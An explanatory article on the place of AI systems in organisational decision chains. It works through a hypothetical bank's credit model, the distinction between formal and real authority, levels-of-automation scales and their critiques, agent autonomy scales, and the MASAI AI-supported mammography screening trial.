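# The position of AI systems in organisational decisions: influence, responsibility and effect on outcomes

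## Where in a decision process can an AI system sit?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies make most of their decisions in stages. One person receives a case, another collects the facts, someone signs, and a letter or payment goes out. A *decision chain* is the sequence of steps, people and systems from the arrival of a case to the action that closes it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system here means any software that produces predictions, texts or choices from data. Such a system can perform almost any step in the chain, and its *position* is the step or steps it performs.

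The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, surveyed firms in 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through several actions with some independence. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most of these agents recommend actions while people decide and execute, and only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments. The detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, and describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Formally, people in these firms still make the decisions that matter most to customers, but how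 far they do so in practice depends on what reaches them and what they can do about it.

### The steps of a decision chain

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides an organisation's decisions into four steps: initiation (someone generates a proposal), ratification (someone chooses which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (someone measures how well the decision-makers did and rewards them accordingly). It groups initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". In some organisations, managers do not bear the financial results of their own decisions, much as a loan officer lends the bank's money. The paper's hypothesis is that these organisations keep management and control separate, so that nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision.

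Four steps are too few to distinguish the roles an AI system can have. Software that fetches a credit record and software that recommends a refusal both fall under initiation, though they affect the applicant very differently. Initiation can be split into six steps: intake, gathering information, filtering and routing, writing options, scoring, and recommending. Choosing, executing and reviewing bring the total to nine, though real processes skip some steps or return to earlier ones.

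### One model, nine places

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000 loan applications a week. It has one model, which uses an applicant's records to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. One applicant this week is a self-employed electrician who wants £20,000 and missed two payments three years ago while ill. The bank can connect the model to any of the nine steps.

At *intake*, the model runs while the electrician fills in the online form. If the estimate is high, the form then requires more documents, and some applicants give up at that point. The loan officer sees only finished applications, so she doesn't know who gave up and cannot call them.

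If the model guides the *gathering of information*, its estimate determines which records the bank orders. The officer sees a file that looks complete. She can ask for another record if she realises one is missing, but the hospital letter that would explain the missed payments is not in any standard source.

In *filtering and routing*, the model sorts the week's applications into, say, 700 for a quick check, 250 for a full reading and 50 for the fraud team. An officer who works through the 250 can change how those applications are handled, but not the other 750. If the model sends the electrician's application to the quick check, a colleague may spend four minutes on it.

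For *writing options*, the bank's software uses the estimate to list options that keep the risk under a limit: £8,000 over two years, £12,000 with a guarantor, or refusal. The officer can choose any of these. A loan of £20,000 over a longer period might suit both sides, but the software does not list it, so she would have to think of it herself and find a field to type it into.

*Scoring* puts a number, perhaps 14%, next to the file. She still sees everything she saw before, but she also has to work out what 14% means for this electrician.

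A system that *recommends* shows the officer the word "refuse" instead of the number. This is a tiny technical change that only requires someone to set a cut-off, for instance at 12%. That person, instead of the officer, now judges how much risk is too much, although the officer can still disagree with the recommendation.

When the model *chooses*, the refusal takes effect without her involvement. She learns of it from the record or when the electrician phones to complain, and she can change it only if the bank has an appeal route.

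An AI system can *execute* a decision after a person has made it. After a loan officer approves a loan, for example, the model may run again on the day of payment and either release the money or hold it, and the officer sees a status line. Recovering the money once it has been released takes time and damages goodwill.

The last position is *reviewing*, where the model compares last month's approvals with its own estimates and gives the branch manager a list of those that look risky. The officer sees no difference in the electrician's file, and the list doesn't change any past loans. But it may well affect the officer's next decision, because she knows the manager will read it.

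When an AI system handles the early steps, the officer keeps the right to decide, but there are applicants, facts and possible terms she doesn't see. When it chooses or executes, she can find out well enough what happened but has difficulty stopping it in time. Engineers have devised numbered scales of automation to order such arrangements, but a description of the steps is enough to show that "the officer makes the final decision" can describe several very different jobs.

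### Position, authority, accountability and influence

A system's place in the decision chain does not determine how powerful it is or who is responsible for the result, although people often assume that it does.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes authority as permission to commit the organisation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) ties authority to particular actions. An actor may be permitted to propose, recommend, approve, execute or stop, and permission for one does not include permission for the others. Accountability is the duty to justify a decision and bear its consequences. Hill, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question and judge what the actor did. Influence is the difference between what the organisation decided with the system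 and what it would have decided without it.

A model's influence at the bank may not match its position or authority. The routing model can't approve or refuse anybody, but it may have a great deal of influence. A recommending model whose advice always matches what the officers would have done anyway has a prominent position but no influence on who gets a loan. Comparing the total number of approvals can miss a model's influence. The bank might approve 600 of its 1,000 applications with or without the model, even if using the model means that 80 people who would have received a loan are turned away and 80 others are approved instead.

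*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output, even though the system does not hold authority as a person in a role does. If the bank's officers need a second signature to approve any application with an estimate above 20%, the estimate limits what they can approve alone, although the model holds no position in the bank.

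### Formal and real authority

The officer who signs a decision has the right to make it, but she may not control it if she depends on others for her information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions.

Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks into possible projects and proposes one. Each of them may or may not find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort, and the subordinate succeeds with probability e. Her favourite project would bring her B. The subordinate's favourite would bring her, on average, only a fraction α of that, because their interests overlap imperfectly. Her expected payoff is

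E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers cases in which the superior knows enough to choose for herself, so the subordinate's proposal makes no difference. The second covers cases in which he knows enough and she does not. She then approves his proposal, because some of the alternatives are bad and she might pick one of them if she chose blindly. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the best she can do given what she knows. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

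In an example with invented numbers, the loan officer is the superior and the model is the subordinate. She studies one file in five closely enough to reach her own view (E = 0.2), and the model's recommendation has a sound basis in nine files out of ten (e = 0.9). Of 1,000 applications, she has formal authority over all of them but real authority over only the 200 she has studied closely. In another 720 (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000), she signs off on the model's soundly based recommendation. In the remaining 80, she has not reached her own view and the model's recommendation has no sound basis.

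The same formula explains why she reads so few files. She gains (1 − α·e)·B by finding out for herself. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of B when the subordinate is informed half the time, and 19% when he is informed nine times in ten. A better model therefore gives her less reason to open the file, and real authority can shift to the model without anyone changing a rule. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also shift real authority towards the subordinate.

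The analogy is limited because their subordinate is a person with private interests, and much of the theory concerns how giving him formal authority makes him work harder. Giving a credit model authority has no such effect. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this part of the theory to the human in a model where an organisation gives the decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but the person needs a motive to study the case. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the person and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

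The points about information and imperfectly overlapping aims do carry over. Aims can differ even if the model has no motives. For example, the bank's developers may have trained it to predict missed payments within twelve months, while the bank earns its money over five years. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gathering authority, and that the gap between formal authority and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. On that reading, real authority over the 720 files lies largely with the people who chose the twelve-month target and the 12% cut-off. For a credit model, it seems sensible to read "the model has real authority" as shorthand for their authority.

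Managers can lose real authority over a decision even when they know the file well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. An officer who reads every file in full still chooses from the three sets of terms on her screen unless she looks for a fourth. A system can also gain authority through its reputation. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that users may come to defer to a system they believe is more competent than they are, whether or not it is, and that this creates an informal hierarchy that does not appear on any organisation chart.

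According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a person's approval is more than a signature only if they can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. An officer with four minutes per file would probably not have time for further checks, and so would fail this test.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, a person must act before the decision takes effect, whereas with a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. For example, if a loan officer in the loop is off sick, applications pile up, but if she is on the loop, the system keeps issuing loans without her.

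Aghion and Tirole described something close to the second arrangement under the name "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts a project without prior approval, and the superior may evaluate it afterwards and stop it. Stopping it has a cost, so she steps in only when the loss would exceed that cost. If reversing a loan costs the bank £400 in staff time and complaints, an officer watching the system will reverse a mistake worth £5,000 but rationally leave one worth £150 alone. Small errors therefore stand even when she notices them all, and a model that makes the same small error 300 times a week can lose the bank a lot of money.

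Neither phrase covers every case. Hill notes that an executive may have exercised authority over automated operational decisions earlier, by approving the objectives, thresholds and permissions, so that governance concerns the policy and its exceptions instead of each transaction. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), regulated firms said the rise of agents challenges the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

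### Reliance and overrides

We cannot tell what a person does in the loop just from knowing that they are in it. Hill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An officer can distrust a model but still follow its output because the queue is long.

*Over-reliance* means following a system when it is wrong, and *automation bias* is the tendency to do so. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the system's output when it is right. Older research used "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same two errors. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation or reverses its action, and it can be good or bad.

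Suppose that the model makes 1,000 recommendations in a week, of which 900 are right, and that the officers override 60. If 20 of those overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 40 reverse a right one, the week contains 80 cases of over-reliance (the wrong recommendations that went through) and 40 of under-reliance. The bank's dashboard shows an override rate of 6%, as it would if all 60 overrides had been corrections. Counting over-reliance and under-reliance also requires knowing which recommendations were right, which is hard to find out for a refused loan.

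### Several positions, and who chose them

Each of the nine placements above puts the model at a single step, but in practice one system can hold several positions at once. The bank's estimate might route the electrician's file, shape the terms on offer, appear on the officer's screen as a recommendation, and later be the standard against which the manager reviews her approvals. If the estimate wrongly counts an illness as irresponsibility, the error affects every step, and the review will flag the officer who got the case right. Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control then fails, even though the organisation chart still shows an officer and a manager.

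The person who works with an AI system may not be the one who chose its level of autonomy, benefits from its deployment or bears formal responsibility for its consequences, as Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) point out in *From Tool to Agent*. The bankers and loan officers among the 16 workers they interviewed passed on approvals and refusals that an automated underwriting system had issued. Sometimes a supplier outside the organisation has made part of the choice, since a purchased product can arrive with cut-offs and default screens already in place. Lewis Silkin reports that third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA holds that the firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought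 it.

An AI system's position can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Hill describes how permission for a bounded use can silently become authority for a broader one, as when colleagues start to treat a summarising tool as an independent check. The bank might introduce the model's score for information only. A year later, management might set a target of four minutes per file, and then ask officers to write a paragraph whenever they approve an application above the cut-off. The software would not have changed, and the manual would still list it under scoring, but most officers would now treat 12% as the line between approving and refusing.

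## How is the degree of automation described and measured?

An AI system can take part in several steps of a decision chain and do more or less of the work at each step. The *degree of automation* is higher the later the system acts in the chain and the less it leaves to people. Engineers have tried to put this on a numbered scale since the 1970s, first for undersea robots and later for aircraft, power stations, cars and AI agents.

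### Ten levels

Early guidance on dividing work between people and machines listed what each did better. People were thought to be better at judgement and inductive reasoning, for example, and machines at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely. A designer would go through a job task by task and assign each task to whichever was better at it.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines remotely controlled vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and no robot of the time could do unfamiliar jobs alone, so operator and computer had to share the work. For example, an operator could record the commands for unscrewing a nut, let the computer run them, and take back control of the arm if something went wrong. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*,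 Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They did not intend the levels as instructions for designers.

Most later work uses a slightly reworded list from 2000, reprinted in an aviation paper by MITRE, an American research organisation. The right-hand column below applies it to the hypothetical bank from the previous section, where a loan officer handles an electrician's application.

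| Level | What the computer does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every loan the bank sells |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three sets of terms |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal goes out when she clicks "confirm" |
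| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out after two hours unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The refusal goes out and she gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | She gets notices of the refusals that the software selects |
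| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The refusal goes out and she has no part in it |

The officer is in the loop up to level 5. At level 6 she is on the loop, which means the system acts unless she objects.

The ten-level list uses one number for three things that can vary separately: how many options the person sees, whether the action needs her consent, and what she learns afterwards. A bank could refuse applicants automatically and send the officer a full explanation each time, or it could require her approval but show her only the applicant's name and an approval button. The list also leaves out most of what happens before the choice. For example, no level describes software that sends 700 of the week's 1,000 applications to a quick check.

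### Four functions, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system therefore has a profile of four levels instead of a single number.

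Most of the nine steps of a decision chain fit these functions. Gathering records is acquisition, scoring is analysis, writing options and recommending are selection, and paying out the loan is implementation. Routing fits less well because it filters information, which is acquisition, but sending an application to a four-minute check is already a small decision about the applicant. There is no separate function for reviewing past decisions.

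Here are the profiles of two versions of the bank's loan system:

| Function | Scoring version | Veto version |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: software orders the standard records | High: the same |
| Information analysis | High: software estimates a 14% risk of non-payment | High: the same |
| Decision selection | None: the officer chooses | High: software chooses, and the officer has two hours to veto |
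| Action implementation | Low: the officer sends the letter or releases the money | High: software does both |

The ten-level list alone would put the scoring version at level 1, the same level as a bank that keeps its files on paper. The profile shows that software does most of the work before the decision.

Researchers also wanted to compare how automated different systems were. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the usual rule that the degree of automation rises when a system works at a higher level within a function or takes on later functions. An alarm that names the problem is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong, and an alarm that also advises on the response is more automated still. By this rule, the veto version clearly has a higher degree of automation than the scoring version.

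The rule can't always rank two versions. Suppose that in another version the officer collects all the records by hand and types them in, and the software then recommends a decision. This version has less automation than the scoring version in acquisition but more in selection. Nobody has established how to weigh record-gathering against a recommendation, so we can't say which version is more automated overall. Even where a ranking exists, it doesn't show how large the difference between two degrees is.

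Parasuraman and his co-authors recommend that designers choose between profiles by looking first at how each affects the performance of the people involved, and then at matters such as the system's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists four things to examine in those people: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. *Situation awareness* means knowing what state the process is in, what that means and what will probably happen next. To assess the veto version, the bank would have to ask whether its officers could still judge a file properly after a year of watching software do it.

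### What happens as automation increases

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks that included process control and aviation. The team expected more automation to help while it worked and to do more harm when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

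Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and they gave two conditions a tied rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

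τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Three versions of the loan software give three pairs to compare. If performance improves with each step up in automation, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If the most automated version does worse than the middle one but better than the least automated, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. The averages across experiments were as follows.

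| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task, while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the most solid of these results. The others varied a lot between experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose strongly in two and showed no relationship in four. Situation awareness fell in five, didn't change in four and rose in two. In one of the exceptions, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people had lower workload and *higher* situation awareness when the computer selected the option.

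The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Six of the experiments compared conditions on either side of that boundary, and their average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. At most three of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the exact size of the second average is not very reliable.

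Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. For the bank, the boundary lies between a screen that shows "14%" and one that shows "refuse". In their meta-analysis, the researchers found no degree of automation that brought benefits without adding some risk. They advise organisations to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may need to take over.

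Other experiments also suggest that selection is different, but they don't support a simple rule that later functions are riskier. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) gave students a simulated control task in which automation switched on and off. The students adapted better when it took over information acquisition or action implementation than when it took over analysis or decision-making. They coped about as well with automated implementation, the last of the four functions, as with automated acquisition, the first. The same report describes an experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) with unreliable automation, in which people who received only information did better than people who received a recommended decision, with or without the information.

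There are two reasons to be careful about applying the meta-analysis to a bank. First, Kendall's tau measures the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so an experiment in which accuracy fell by 1% and one in which it fell by 40% could give the same τ. Second, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. A credit model more often fails by giving a wrong estimate that looks like all the others, so nobody gets a signal to take over. The researchers did count people who followed wrong advice, but they treated this as a sign of poor situation awareness, together with questionnaires and other measures.

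### Do the results hold for trained professionals?

Critics objected first to the idea of levels and later to the data. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) rejected the view that autonomy is a single quantity. They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. The bank's model might be very good at pricing loans but have no permission to issue them. Another model might have permission to issue loans but be poor at judging self-employed applicants. Rating both as "medium autonomy" would hide the risk that the second model will act on a poor judgement.

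In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on levels of automation, with replies from other specialists. According to EE World Online's summary, Kaber discussed several criticisms of the levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. He accepted that experiments on levels often produce conflicting results, but he wanted to keep the approach and make it more detailed because the levels are convenient and designers have no good substitute.

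Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought he was being too generous. They questioned how useful a convenient model is if it predicts poorly, and argued that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They re-examined the evidence in the meta-analysis and found that only four of its 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Two of the four used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. They added an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures.

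In these five experiments, the τ values for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0, +1 and 0, which average close to zero. None of the four that measured situation awareness found a loss, and among the nuclear operators it rose with automation, with a large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the levels might predict how students behave after a few hours of training on a simple task, but that there was little evidence for using them in complex workplaces. Onnasch and her colleagues had reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off.

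After the nuclear experiment was published in full, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) responded with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected to the kind of automation the experiment used, its assessment of situation awareness and its lack of a suitable measure of routine performance. They also thought the experiment might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support.

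Their title makes a fair point about the wider evidence. Of the five experiments with non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers has a result for taking over after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. The other four cannot show whether professionals avoid the losses that students suffered. On routine performance, however, Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument, because a benefit found reliably among students is a weak basis for designing a control room if it disappears on average among professionals.

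Loan officers fall between the two groups. They have training and experience, but reading one file at a time is a simpler job than running a reactor. The bank could treat the boundary between "14%" and "refuse" as a hypothesis and test it. For example, it could have the officers decide without the recommendation for one afternoon a month and check whether their judgements get worse over the year.

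People who run complex systems have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the American aviation regulator on airlines that began with a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that don't fall into a single order. MITRE notes that some aircraft operators recognise just three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it engaged for hours with the flight management computer. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling asked whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

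Car makers and regulators have adopted a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, published by the engineering body SAE. The scale is useful as a shared vocabulary, but it excludes automatic emergency braking, even though a car that brakes by itself has taken over part of the driving. The levels also don't measure how demanding the driver's job is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies of partly automated driving found the workload unsuitable, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

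In his reply to Kaber, which EE World Online quotes, Sheridan suggests that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error rather than science.

### Scales for AI agents

The older scales mostly describe one decision or one continuous task. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anybody looks at its work. For the bank, an agent might write to the electrician, order his records, negotiate terms and prepare the contract. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

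- As an *operator*, the officer directs the work and calls on the agent for particular tasks.
- As a *collaborator*, she plans and works alongside the agent, and either of them can take over a part.
- As a *consultant*, she gives advice and preferences when the agent, which now leads the work, asks for them.
- As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something that needs permission.
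- As an *observer*, she can watch the agent and shut it down, but the agent doesn't consult her.

Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. The bank could buy a highly capable agent and still make it ask before every letter. The roles are also easier to picture than a number, although the approver's role depends heavily on someone else's list of what needs approval. If the agent needs permission only for loans above £15,000, the officer will see the electrician's £20,000 application but miss a badly judged loan of £14,000.

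The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) rates tasks instead of products, by how much human involvement each task needs. At H1 the agent does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input at a few key points. At H3 the agent and the human work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs substantial human input to finish the task, and at H5 it can't work without continuous human involvement. The researchers asked 1,500 workers what they wanted for tasks in their own occupations, and asked AI experts what was technically possible. The workers' answers are preferences, which may differ from the experts' judgements and from what employers eventually install.

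The Human Agency Scale also runs in the opposite direction from the others, with higher levels meaning more human involvement. "Level 5" means continuous human involvement on Shao and colleagues' scale, a user who only observes on Feng and colleagues', a car that needs no driver on SAE's, and a computer that waits for approval on the ten-level list. If a supplier offers the bank a "level 5 system" without naming the scale, the bank can't tell how automated the system is.

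### Anthropic's ratings of its own research

A company can also use a scale to track how its work changes over time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for its own AI research and development in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At this level, which Anthropic calls AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision.

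Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. This could distort the result in either direction. A model might credit Claude with a plan that a researcher had suggested in conversation, or miss work that left little written record. People could rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, which would show how often they disagree with the model.

The percentage also depends on where the "leads" level begins. Suppose that in February Claude already did most of the work on many tasks, but researchers still wrote the plans. If Claude then began writing the plans too, all those tasks could move into "leads" within a few months, and the share would jump even though the amount of work Claude did had grown only moderately. Claude's role can also change a lot within a level without changing the share. The rise from under 1% to 26% is evidence of a real change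 in how Anthropic works, but it doesn't show that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

### What a level number leaves out

Before buying a system, the bank can use a number to tell whether a letter would wait for the officer or go out without her, if it knows which scale the number comes from. A profile of the four functions can also show which skills she would still practise.

Two branches can have the same level of automation and still work very differently. Suppose both use level 5, where nothing happens until an officer approves. An officer in one branch handles 10 files a day and can telephone applicants, while an officer in the other handles 120 and has four minutes for each. The level is also the same whether the model is wrong once in 10 files or once in 1,000, and whether the bank's own risk committee or a supplier chose the 12% cut-off. The level doesn't measure the system's influence,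 which depends on what the officers would have decided without it. It also doesn't determine who is responsible for a bad refusal, and the law has its own categories for that.

A single number works especially badly when the bank treats applications differently. It might let software approve the 700 simple applications and notify an officer (level 7), give officers a recommendation on another 250 (level 4), and leave the 50 suspected frauds entirely to investigators (level 1). The average level is 5.95, although no application is handled at level 6. Reporting the three groups separately, with the number of applications in each, would be more informative. The bank would also need to examine the software that sorts the applications, because it determines whether a person looks at the electrician's file.

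## What changes when the system gathers, filters or routes cases?

Software that gathers, filters or routes cases can change results even when people make every final decision. For example, a loan officer can't approve an application that never reaches her.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose the hypothetical bank installs software that turns some applications away before anybody reads them. Of the week's 1,000 applicants, 600 would repay their loans. The filter passes 80% of those 600, which is 480 people, and the officer recognises 90% of the creditworthy applicants she sees, which is 432. The share of creditworthy applicants that the chain finds is

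0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

Training the officer can't do much about this. Even if she recognised every good applicant she saw, she would approve only 480 of the 600, or 80%, because the filter removes the rest. Her record includes the 48 good applicants she refused but not the 120 who never reached her, so a manager looking for lost customers would probably start by examining her decisions.

An average pass rate of 80% can also hide large differences between groups. If 500 of the creditworthy applicants are employees and 100 are self-employed, the filter might pass 86% of the employees (430) and only 50% of the self-employed (50). Half of the creditworthy applicants in the electrician's position would then have no chance of a loan, however fairly the officer treats those who pass the filter.

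The bank could use the same software and the same officer differently, and lend to anyone whom either of them accepts. A creditworthy applicant then loses out only if both make a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chain finds

1 − (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.98.

The drawback is more false alarms, which for a lender means loans to people who won't repay. Suppose the software wrongly accepts 20% of the other 400 applicants and the officer wrongly accepts 10%.

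| | Both must accept | Either may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants who get a loan (of 600) | 432 | 588 |
| Other applicants who get a loan (of 400) | 8 | 112 |
| Applications the officer has to read | 560 | 440 |

In the first arrangement she reads the applications the software accepted, and in the second she reads the ones it rejected. The second brings in 156 more good loans and 104 more bad ones, so it is more profitable only if a bad loan loses less than one and a half times what a good one earns. A bank that loses most of £20,000 when a borrower defaults will lose far more than that.

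In breast screening, by contrast, missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test, so many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In Germany the two read independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then decide the case, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This final step removes some false alarms.

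The 98% figure depends heavily on the officer and the software making independent mistakes. If the software also misses every good applicant the officer would miss, the two together find only 90%, no better than the officer alone. Radiologists seem to share many of their mistakes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading in Sweden finds about 5 per 1,000, so the second reader adds roughly 10%. If two readers each found 70% of cancers and their mistakes were independent, together they would find 91%, or 30% more than one reader alone. The comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes different programmes, but the gap between 10% and 30% is large.

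Software can also act as an extra reader that never removes a case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Any examination that the software scored above a set risk level went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

### Routing mammograms: the MASAI trial

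Swedish researchers tested a routing system in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening with two readers or screening with AI support. After 19 exclusions, the analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

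The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but most no longer got a second reading.

This saves work because most cancers get the highest score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. For every 1,000 women, the rule needs about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, and most of the cancers still get two readers. If the programme had used the software as a filter and shown radiologists only the examinations that scored 10, it would have missed about 13% of the cancers it now finds.

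The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the table below, the counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the detection rates from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the numbers of readings from the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,033 women.

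| Measure | AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings in the interim analysis | 46,345 | 83,231 |

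The radiologists did 44% less reading. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that they fell. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have made anyone ill.

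In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The European position paper leans towards a genuine benefit, because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help to settle this, since fewer cancers should appear in the AI group if the software found them early.

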